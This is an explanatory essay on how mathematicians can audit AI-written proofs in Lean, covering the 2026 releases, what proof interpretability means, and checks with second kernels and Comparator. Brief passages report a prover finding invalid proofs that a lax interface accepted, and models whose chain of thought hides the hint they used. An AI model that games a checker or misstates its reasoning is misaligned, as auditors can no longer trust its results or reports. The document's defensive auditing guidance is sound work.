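# Auditing machine-generated mathematical proofs: which representations let a mathematician check them

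## What a machine-written proof consists of

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms and earlier results, in steps that other people can check. Until recently, people wrote proofs in prose for other people to read. In 2026 AI systems began to solve open research problems in large numbers, and their proofs often come in two versions. The written proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, and the formal proof is in the language of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that stores definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every inference mechanically.

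Mathematicians wanted this kind of check well before AI could write proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Hales turned to a proof assistant, as The Indian Express recounts in an October 2026 article on AI and mathematics. The formalisation took about 20 human work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script. Formal proofs stayed rare because they required so much work. AI systems now write them in hours or days, so an auditor may well have a machine-checked proof before anyone has understood the argument.

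### One theorem in Lean

Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its main shared library of formal mathematics is mathlib, which a community of mathematicians writes and reviews. With mathlib loaded, these four lines prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
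  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, m and n, gives the names `hm` and `hn` to the hypotheses that each is even, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. `Even` comes from mathlib, which defines a number n as even if there is some r with n = r + r. Strictly, the formal statement also includes this definition and any others it relies on, because a reader needs them to know what the theorem means.

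The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the next part of the argument. Since m is even, there is a number a with m = a + a, and the first `obtain` extracts that number and names the equation `ha`. The next line does the same for n. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n and uses `omega`, a tactic that settles linear arithmetic over the integers and natural numbers automatically, to prove the remaining equation. A person reading the script learns that the equation holds but not how `omega` derived it. That hardly matters here, but in a long machine-written proof much of the reasoning can take place inside such calls.

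Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, a complete formal object that spells out every inference. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, propositions are types and proofs are programs, so the proof term for `sum_even` is a program that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns a third number, with evidence that it is half their sum. The kernel, the small core program of the proof assistant, checks that this program has the type given by the statement. The guarantee holds even if the tactics are faulty or a model wrote them carelessly, because the kernel rejects any incorrect term they produce.

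Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. If the author put it in place of the last line, Lean would compile the file with a warning and let later theorems use `sum_even` as if someone had proved it. Any result that depends on a `sorry`, even indirectly, is unproved. The command `#print axioms sum_even` reveals this by listing everything the theorem assumes without proof. Ordinary mathlib mathematics needs at most three such assumptions: `propext` (propositions that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any non-empty type) and `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient). An author can add another axiom in one line, even the theorem being audited, so an auditor checks the list for anything beyond these three.

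If the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. A small risk remains that the kernel itself has a bug. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that someone could exploit such a bug to get invalid reasoning accepted. The usual precaution is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel as well.

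The larger gap is that a formal statement may not mean what was intended. Suppose that the file above had its own definition of `Even`, which by mistake required only that n = r for some r. Every number would then be even, and the kernel would accept a shorter proof of a worthless theorem. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) distinguish the validity of the derivation, which the kernel checks, from whether the formal statement means what the informal question meant and whether the result is significant, which the kernel cannot check. They argue that no machine could settle the question of meaning even in principle, because a mechanical comparison would need a formal version of the informal question, and checking that version raises the same problem. The argument shows that a human has to judge the meaning at some point, but not that someone must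 do so afresh for every proof. Where mathlib already contains a statement of the problem that many people have read, software can compare the new theorem with it.

### What an auditor receives

A full release contains six kinds of object, and different people or programs check them.

| Object | What it is | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | The argument in mathematical prose | Human readers, sometimes another model |
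| Formal statement | The theorem as written in Lean | Someone who knows the mathematics and reads Lean |
| Definitions | The terms in the statement, from mathlib or local to the project | The same person; mathlib's definitions have had many readers already |
| Formal proof | The files of tactics | Lean, which turns them into a proof term |
| Proof term | The complete formal object | The kernel, and any independent checker |
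| Repository metadata | The publisher's record of axioms, uses of `sorry` and review | Anyone can recompute the axioms and the `sorry` count; the review status rests on the publisher's word |

The repository behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, has nearly all of these parts. Kallel and El Louadi found that its ten proof modules total 20.6 megabytes, while twelve separate files containing only the statements total 55.6 kilobytes. Those small files make up most of the audit surface, the part a person must read to know what the proofs establish. They introduce 218 local definitions where they might have used mathlib's. The metadata lists no unproved steps, only the three standard axioms, and a review status of "agent-reviewed" for the whole development. Kallel and El Louadi take this status to mean that no human specialist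 checked the statements against the original questions. That is a natural reading, though strictly the label means only that a model did the reviewing.

Some releases include an account of how the model reached its result. OpenAI supplied a narration of the model's thinking for each August problem, and ten summaries for its much larger October release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Such an account may help a reader find the idea of a proof, but it is not part of the proof and the kernel does not check it.

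### Two routes to a formal proof

Usually the prose comes first. For the August results, OpenAI's model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts from them, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. When an AI system translates mathematical prose into a formal language, this is called autoformalisation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents reached its resolution of a problem about fluid motion in September, about 88 hours after launch, and that formalisation and verification with another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours. Longer arguments can take weeks to formalise. OpenAI dates its prose proof on Yang–Mills theory to 9 September and the finished formalisation to 16 October, in an announcement that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

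The same technique works on proofs written by people. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September that its Claude model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) wrote that people had overlooked how the prose and Lean proofs in OpenAI's September announcement arrived together, which was notable because formal proofs had been tedious to produce until very recently.

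The kernel checks the formal proof, not the accompanying prose. A model that finds a gap while formalising an argument can repair or bypass it without changing the manuscript. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported in October that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying paper. The formal and written versions can also differ in strength.

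On the other route, the search takes place in Lean from the start. Someone writes the formal statement, a language model proposes a proof, and Lean checks it and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 353 open Erdős problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their most capable agent resolved 9 of them, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A basic agent that only alternated between generating proofs and checking them matched the Erdős results but cost more on the hardest problems.

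A proof found this way may reach the auditor with no written argument. Somebody then has to translate the Lean code back into prose, which is called informalisation, and AI systems do this too. Woit noted in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that when the Yang–Mills code became public in November without its manuscript, other groups began using AI agents within hours to derive explanatory documents from it.

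### The releases of 2026

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, and conjectured an upper bound of $n^{1+o(1)}$, barely more than linear growth. The model found configurations with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ = 0.014 works. Outside mathematicians had checked the model's written proof, and five of them, including Sawin, published a shorter, digested version on the day of the announcement. In *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts told Scientific American that the result would have been less convincing without that human clean-up.

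The ten results of 1 August ranged from sphere packing to lattice problems that matter for cryptography. Quartz (2026) reported that they came as a 249-page manuscript and Lean files with no `sorry`s. The formal side was in much better order than in May, but the human side was worse. Experts complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for a decade. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still disputing one of the ten, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups and their von Neumann algebras, despite the Lean check.

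On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It claimed to have proved that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth external force and with finite energy throughout, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. This is statement C of the official problem, and OpenAI claimed statement D as well. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof.

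The 6 October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" but gives no count. According to The Indian Express, the repository gives the count as 300 of 719 main results, about 42%, after OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems posed to the model at about 4,000, and report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, and worried mainly about the results without a Lean version, which were the majority, according to Infobae, citing Scientific American.

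On 26 October OpenAI made three more claims and asked outside experts to organise the study of them. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In one, OpenAI claims to settle the Kakeya conjecture, on sets that contain a line segment in every direction, in all dimensions. In another, it claims to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, has no subexponential algorithm. Root.cz reports in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that the Lean version of this refutation proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Enter.co, in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the experts who agreed to examine the refutation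 wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

The remaining claim was the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript while it compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem. Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, although its members did not claim to understand the prose proof fully. The committee released the remaining material on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, disclosed that the formal theorem first offered had been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, and that the submission then passed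 the committee's stronger tests. Woit still objects that the official text of the Millennium problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. That dispute, too, is about what the theorem means, so the kernel cannot settle it.

The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate checkers validated the exported proof. The organisations behind Lean and mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also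 claims the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

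## What it means for a proof to be interpretable

An auditor needs to understand the proof itself, whereas interpretability in AI research usually means explaining how a model produces its output. The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis would be no easier to read if a person had written them, and a full account of what happened inside Claude would not show whether they are correct.

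### The model and the proof

A derivation is valid if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, regardless of how it was produced. A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof term in the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search. Human checkers can do the same. William McCune's computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, was only half a page long, but it used substitutions so strange that no human had found them in 60 years, as Aaronson notes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. Anyone with patience can verify those substitutions without knowing how the program found them.

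The origin of a proof affects how suspicious a reader should be before checking it. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". Well-written prose from a model is therefore weak evidence that the argument is valid.

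Researchers have published little on what happens inside models that prove theorems, and none of that work offers a way to audit a proof. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) adds a chosen direction to a prover's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to steer it towards informal reasoning. This improved proof search, apparently by making the output more structured, but the paper leaves open how informal reasoning guides formal proving inside a model. *Ablation and the Meno* (2026) feeds finished proofs to the model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and uses the activations at its 25th layer to map which proofs of a theorem resemble each other. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) also represents proofs as points in a space, using a small network trained only on sequences of tactics. Neither of the 2026 papers explains how a prover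 found its proof.

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, is much easier to read, but it may not record how the model reached the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and others in which a model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) discusses testing this by altering the intermediate text and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the text is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

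The chain of thought may also fail as a derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that training for correct answers rewards any text that helps the model reach them, valid or not. However, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes an audit of a model rewarded only for correct final answers to logic problems. In 89.4% of its correct attempts, the answer followed from what the model had already established, and the paper considers this figure an underestimate. This is good evidence that the text was mostly valid, though it does not show that the model relied on that text.

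A chain of thought could still help an auditor, because a reader can check the mathematics in it whether or not it shaped the answer. It might supply motivation, which formal code leaves out. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write an informal thought before each tactic, and the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts rose from 43.4% to 46.3%. They had to generate the training thoughts retrospectively, from the correct tactics.

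Failed attempts can be useful too. For instance, if the model found a counterexample to a stronger lemma, the reader learns why the proof uses a weaker one. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes how its author's time–space tradeoffs came out of a failed attempt to show that the complexity classes NP and L are different. OpenAI's compressed summaries from October may omit many such attempts.

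### Five questions an audit may answer

Someone who asks whether a proof is "right" may want to know any of five things:

1. Validity: does the conclusion follow from the axioms and definitions?
2. Meaning: does the formal statement mean what its authors claim to have proved?
3. Match: is the written argument the one that the kernel checked?
4. Steps: can a person follow each step?
5. Idea: can a person explain the idea of the proof and use it elsewhere?

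A proof can meet one of these criteria and fail the next. With the faulty definition of `Even`, a derivation can be valid while the theorem does not mean what it appears to mean. OpenAI's first formal theorem on Yang–Mills theory had a milder version of this problem.

A formal proof can establish the right theorem without matching the written proof. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) gives a toy proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). A formal proof might instead write the expression as n(n + 3) and use the fact that one of two integers that differ by 3 is even. The kernel would accept this proof, but it would not catch an error in the written calculation. Anders Hansen's team reported a mismatch between the paper and the code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

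Sometimes we know exactly which argument the computer checked, but nobody can read it. In 2016 a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, settled a question about Pythagorean triples and produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes. The certificate is the whole argument, so it trivially matches what the computer checked. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) estimate that checking it takes about two days on a modern computing cluster.

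Even when a person can follow every step, the idea may remain obscure. Don Zagier published a famous example in 1990, a very short proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Consider all triples (x, y, z) of positive integers with x² + 4yz = p, and the rule

$$
(x,y,z)\mapsto
\begin{cases}
(x+2z,\; z,\; y-x-z) & \text{if } x<y-z\\
(2y-x,\; y,\; x-y+z) & \text{if } y-z<x<2y\\
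(x-2y,\; x-y+z,\; y) & \text{if } x>2y.
\end{cases}
$$

Applying the rule twice returns the original triple, so the rule pairs off all the triples except (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), which it leaves unchanged. The number of triples is therefore odd. Swapping y and z also pairs triples off, and since their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. That triple has y = z, which gives p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last gives 13 = 3² + 2².

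All of this is school algebra, but nothing in the proof shows where the rule came from. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses it as an example of a proof that many mathematicians can easily verify but struggle to understand.

People can also grasp the idea of a proof that is not yet valid. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts soon believed that it was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, as William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). They were right about the idea, but a reviewer then found a significant flaw that, according to Live Science, took Wiles another year to fix.

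### Surveyability

Philosophers began to argue about what a proof needs after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one configuration from a certain list, and that a map containing any of these configurations cannot be the smallest, so no such map exists. The list led to more than a thousand subcases, and they needed a computer to work through them.

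*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko held that proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable by people, and formalisable. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because no person could verify its computations in a lifetime. Our confidence in those computations rests on empirical facts about computers. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori, that is, partly from experience, and that the concept of proof would have to change to include its proof.

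Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. An argument does not become a different kind of thing when a reader fails to follow it, whether it comes from a mathematician or a computer. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computation was partly empirical but thought calculation by hand was too, so nothing had changed. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved by computer only a posteriori, but noted that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

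Teller seems right about what a proof is. But an auditor has to verify the proof, and Tymoczko's point holds for verification because the verdict depends on software and hardware. The formal proof that Gonthier describes in *Formal Proof* later replaced trust in special-purpose programs with trust in a proof assistant, but it did not make the cases any more readable.

Secco and Pereira also find that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if people can check each step and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, since its outline fits in a paragraph, but not locally surveyable. With a million lines of Lean, global surveyability is often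 the best an auditor can hope for, and the kernel has to check the individual steps.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing and using it, not by checking its proof step by step. They were criticising program verification, which tries to show by long formal derivations that software works correctly. They described a mathematical proof as a message that its author tries out on colleagues and circulates as a draft. If the proof survives, confidence in the theorem grows as readers put the proof in their own terms and others generalise it, use it in new proofs and connect it to other fields.

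The paper describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The evidence favored the American result only after a third group supported it with a different proof. The paper argues that formal verifications cannot go through this process because nobody can really read them, so people must either believe them blindly or not at all.

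This last claim now looks too strong. Readers can gain confidence in a formal proof without reading it by running independent checkers on it, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis. Formal proofs can also be easier to change than the paper allowed. A comment under *The Purpose of Proofs* cites a talk by Tao about formalising his and his colleagues' proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. When someone suggested an improvement to a small early step, the formal version let them derive the better final constant at once. Lipton himself reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that a colleague of the editor who was about to reprint the paper had accused it of polemical overreach.

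The description of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem has held up better. The people who formalised the Freiman–Ruzsa proof already understood it. If nobody has retold or generalised a machine-written proof, the social process has barely started, and acceptance depends for now on the kernel and on whoever read the statement.

### Whether a kernel check is enough

Yu and Jia call people who are content with a kernel-checked proof that nobody understands accelerationists. They give the accelerationists' main historical argument, which is that Newton's calculus was in use for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous, so technology may run ahead of understanding again. This precedent seems to count against their view. Early users of calculus lacked rigour but had ideas they could apply and extend, which a kernel-checked proof that nobody understands does not provide.

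Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London offered a better precedent when he told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, "and that's fine". The situation is still not quite the same, because in his example someone understands every part. Tao told the same outlet that requiring AI systems to write their proofs in a formal language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong arguments. That seems right, but he was referring to whether the arguments are valid.

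The traditionalists in Yu and Jia's account, by contrast, deny that something is a proof if no human can understand its internal logic. Yu and Jia look for a compromise. Each verifier *a*, human or machine, has a budget β(*a*) for time and effort and a tolerance δ(*a*) for lost meaning. Every proof *P* should have a reduced version, Φ(*P*), that takes no more than β(*a*) to check, diverges from *P* by at most δ(*a*), and is accepted by *a*. They admit that there is no standard way to measure the divergence. The verifier also only has to accept the reduced version, and people can accept a summary without understanding the proof.

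### Understanding as the aim

Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose mainly because people wanted to understand the proof, not because they doubted the theorem. He argued that mathematicians make progress by finding ways for people to think about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this.

Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, structures that divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a conventional, formidable style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. He thought they left because the proofs were hard to learn and there was little credit left for others to earn, not because the field had run out of good questions. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent out notes that tried to convey how he really thought, and the mailing list grew to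 about 1,200 people. This is one man's recollection, and the two fields differed in other ways, but it is a reason to worry that releasing hundreds of correct theorems that few people can follow could drive mathematicians away.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) cautions that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, using his geometrisation theorem as an example, so he was defending his own work. They replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding exists on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. An auditor from outside the field will probably rely more on written detail than a mathematician like Thurston would.

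Correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to give understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue the same about formal correctness and a proof's epistemic value. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem shows that an incorrect proof can be valuable. Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later, yet Appel and Haken's proof has the same general structure, with far more cases. The philosopher Yehuda Rav explained in 1999 that this is possible because proofs carry methods and strategies that go well beyond the theorem, which is also why mathematicians look for new proofs of old results. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) takes up Rav's account and raises the concern that certified proofs will become abundant while methods that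 people can learn from them lag behind.

### Understanding as an ability

It is hard to audit a proof for understanding if understanding is only a feeling. Jeremy Avigad proposed in 2008 that understanding a proof consists of abilities, such as outlining the argument, explaining why a step is natural and generalising the result. In *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (2023), he considers whether the conceptual understanding that mathematicians value can be reconciled with the computational understanding they get from recent computer-assisted work in discrete geometry. A reader of a proof with thousands of machine-checked cases may well have to settle for computational understanding in places.

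Hamami and Morris start from Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know whether each step of a proof is correct and why the steps come in one order rather than another. They offer a single definition, that someone understands a proof if she can rationally reconstruct its plan. The plan is a tree with the intention to prove the theorem at the top. Each intention branches into more specific ones, until the branches end in single inferences. In the proof about n² + 3n, the top intention has three branches: prove the claim for even n, prove it for odd n, and infer it for all n. The reader has to recover this tree and reproduce for herself the reasoning that led from each intention to the ones below it.

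Lean's tactics work similarly, replacing a goal with smaller goals. A tactic script therefore shows the reader much of the tree, until a call such as `omega` closes a branch without showing the steps. The script does not give the reasons for the branching. Those reasons are also missing from Zagier's proof, where the tree is small but few readers could see why anyone would choose that rule.

Hamami and Morris wrote about plans that mathematical agents construct. A language model may have produced its proof without a plan, or with one that nobody can recover from its activations. The definition probably still works if the reader is allowed to build a plan that a sensible mathematician could have followed, since such a plan is enough to explain and adapt the proof.

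### Measuring interpretability

If understanding is an ability, an auditor can test for it by planting an error and asking a reader to find it. In the proof about n² + 3n, the auditor could change 2k² + 5k + 2 to 2k² + 5k + 1. A faulty definition in the formal statement would test whether the reader understands the statement, and prose describing a different method would test whether she notices that it no longer matches the code. The test should also include proofs without errors, because a reader who objects to everything will find every mistake. Passing shows that the reader can follow the steps, but not that she has grasped the idea. For example, someone could catch a wrong sign in Zagier's rule without knowing why the rule works.

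Comprehension questions can go further. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues proposed seven kinds in 2012, for undergraduate courses. Applied to the same proof, they might look like this:

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What must exist for n² + 3n to be even? |
| Logical role of a statement | Why does the proof assume that n = 2k + 1? |
| Justification of a claim | Why does the form 2(2k² + 5k + 2) settle the odd case? |
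| High-level summary | What is the argument in one sentence? |
| Structure | How do the two calculations combine to prove the theorem? |
| Transfer to another problem | Can the same method show that n² + 5n is even? |
| Illustration by example | What does the proof do when n = 7? |

The first three questions concern particular lines, while the other four require an understanding of the whole proof. A reader who can answer only the first three has followed the steps without understanding the idea behind them.

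Reconstruction is more demanding because the reader puts the proof away and rebuilds it from the theorem, explaining each choice, so memorizing it is not enough. This is close to what Hamami and Morris mean by understanding, and it resembles how experts read. According to the research that *Explorable Proofs* (2026) reviews, experts look for the big picture and for methods they can reuse, and they test claims on examples, whereas novices tend to reason in the abstract.

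The hardest test is to adapt the proof to variants, ideally including one where the method works and one where it fails. The method still works for n² + 5n but fails for n² + 2n, where the odd case gives 4k² + 8k + 3, an odd number. A reader who understands the proof should be able to point to that line. With research-level proofs, a successful adaptation can itself be a new result. Will Sawin's explicit exponent for the unit distance problem is strong evidence that at least one person understood what OpenAI's model had found.

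It is easier to ask readers which version of a proof they prefer than to test how well they understand it. In *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, mathematicians generally preferred the tool's format to plain Lean and named intuition and signposting as the main aids to understanding, but their preference does not show that they understood the proofs better in that format.

All of these results depend on the reader. Thurston found that he could explain parts of his work on three-dimensional spaces to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture, and that for other parts the reverse was true. Auditors who call a proof interpretable should therefore report who read it, how long the reader took, and whether an AI system helped. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the answers came from the reader or from the model.

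## Checking what has been formally proved

Software can mostly settle whether a proof is valid, and anyone who can use a command line can run it. Only a reader who knows the subject can judge whether the formal statement means what its authors claim. It makes sense to run the software first, because nobody needs to study the statement of a theorem whose proof has a gap.

### Rebuilding the project

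The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A prover that searches for anything the checker accepts can exploit the checker's weaknesses even if nobody intended it to. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover that worked through an interface that did not send every step to the kernel. The prover found 12 invalid proofs that the interface accepted. The one printed in the paper is an invalid proof of a true theorem, and Lean itself rejects it. The interface's developers later added the missing check.

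An auditor should therefore compile the finished files with Lean itself, using the revision and Lean version that the publisher names. For OpenAI's August repository, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) used revision 94bc0fe of 2 August and Lean 4.32.0. A build without errors or warnings rules out an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and accidental bugs in the tactics, but the theorem may still depend on an unproved lemma in another file. Building a project also runs any code it contains, so an auditor who does not trust the publisher should build it on an isolated machine.

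### Looking for gaps and extra axioms

A text search for `sorry` is quick, but it can flag harmless uses and miss real gaps. The August repository deliberately uses `sorry` in files that state the theorems without proving them, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn readers not to count these as gaps in the actual proofs. A search of the project's own files also misses any `sorry` in an imported package. Lean turns every `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so the command `#print axioms` reveals any that a theorem depends on, including those in imported packages.

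Besides any added axioms, the same list may contain `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means that compiled code did a calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. The Lean Language Reference describes this as generally safe inside certain well-tested tactics, but elsewhere it can let through invalid proofs. Independent checkers cannot verify any proof that relies on the compiler, because they have no access to it. The software company noze's review of the August release, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), reports that the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no calls to `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on the compiler in this way.

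In the Lean community's chat archive, Rute (2025) argued that a proper checking tool should not rely on the command that lists the axioms, because that command is user-interface code and may have bugs. He wanted a tool that checks exported proofs in a trusted kernel and tracks the axioms they use.

### Rechecking with another kernel

Lean stores the results of a build in compiled files. A program called lean4checker reads the proofs from these files and runs them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that got into the files without passing the kernel, whether through a bug in Lean or code that bypassed the kernel. But lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, so it cannot find a mistake in that kernel, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the format of the files.

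Finding a kernel bug takes a kernel that someone else wrote. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's official kernel. This alternative can check all of mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Another kernel, nanoda, needs the programming language Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena compares kernels on a public set of 140 valid and 97 invalid proofs. A kernel that accepts one of the invalid proofs has a soundness bug and may let false theorems through. Using two kernels protects against this unless both have the same weakness, but it does not protect against a contradiction in Lean's logic, which both kernels implement.

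### Comparing the proof with a separate statement

All of this shows that some theorem has a complete proof. It may not be the theorem in the announcement, because a Lean project can change what notation means or define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, addresses this by keeping the statement apart from the proof. The auditor writes the theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` where the proof would go:

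```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := sorry
```

The publisher supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a real proof. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results. It accepts the solution only if the two theorem statements and every definition they use match, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. A solution with the faulty `Even` from the first section would fail because its definition differs from mathlib's. The auditor can also turn on nanoda as a second kernel. SafeVerify, also listed on Reservoir, makes a similar comparison but takes compiled files as input. Comparator avoids loading such files because an attacker could craft malicious ones.

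Comparator assumes that nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. An auditor who has rebuilt the project should run Comparator on a different machine.

It also matters who wrote the challenge. OpenAI's August repository includes challenge files for all its main results and turns on the second kernel, which is good practice. But if Comparator passes with those files, the proofs establish the statements OpenAI wrote, and someone still has to read those statements.

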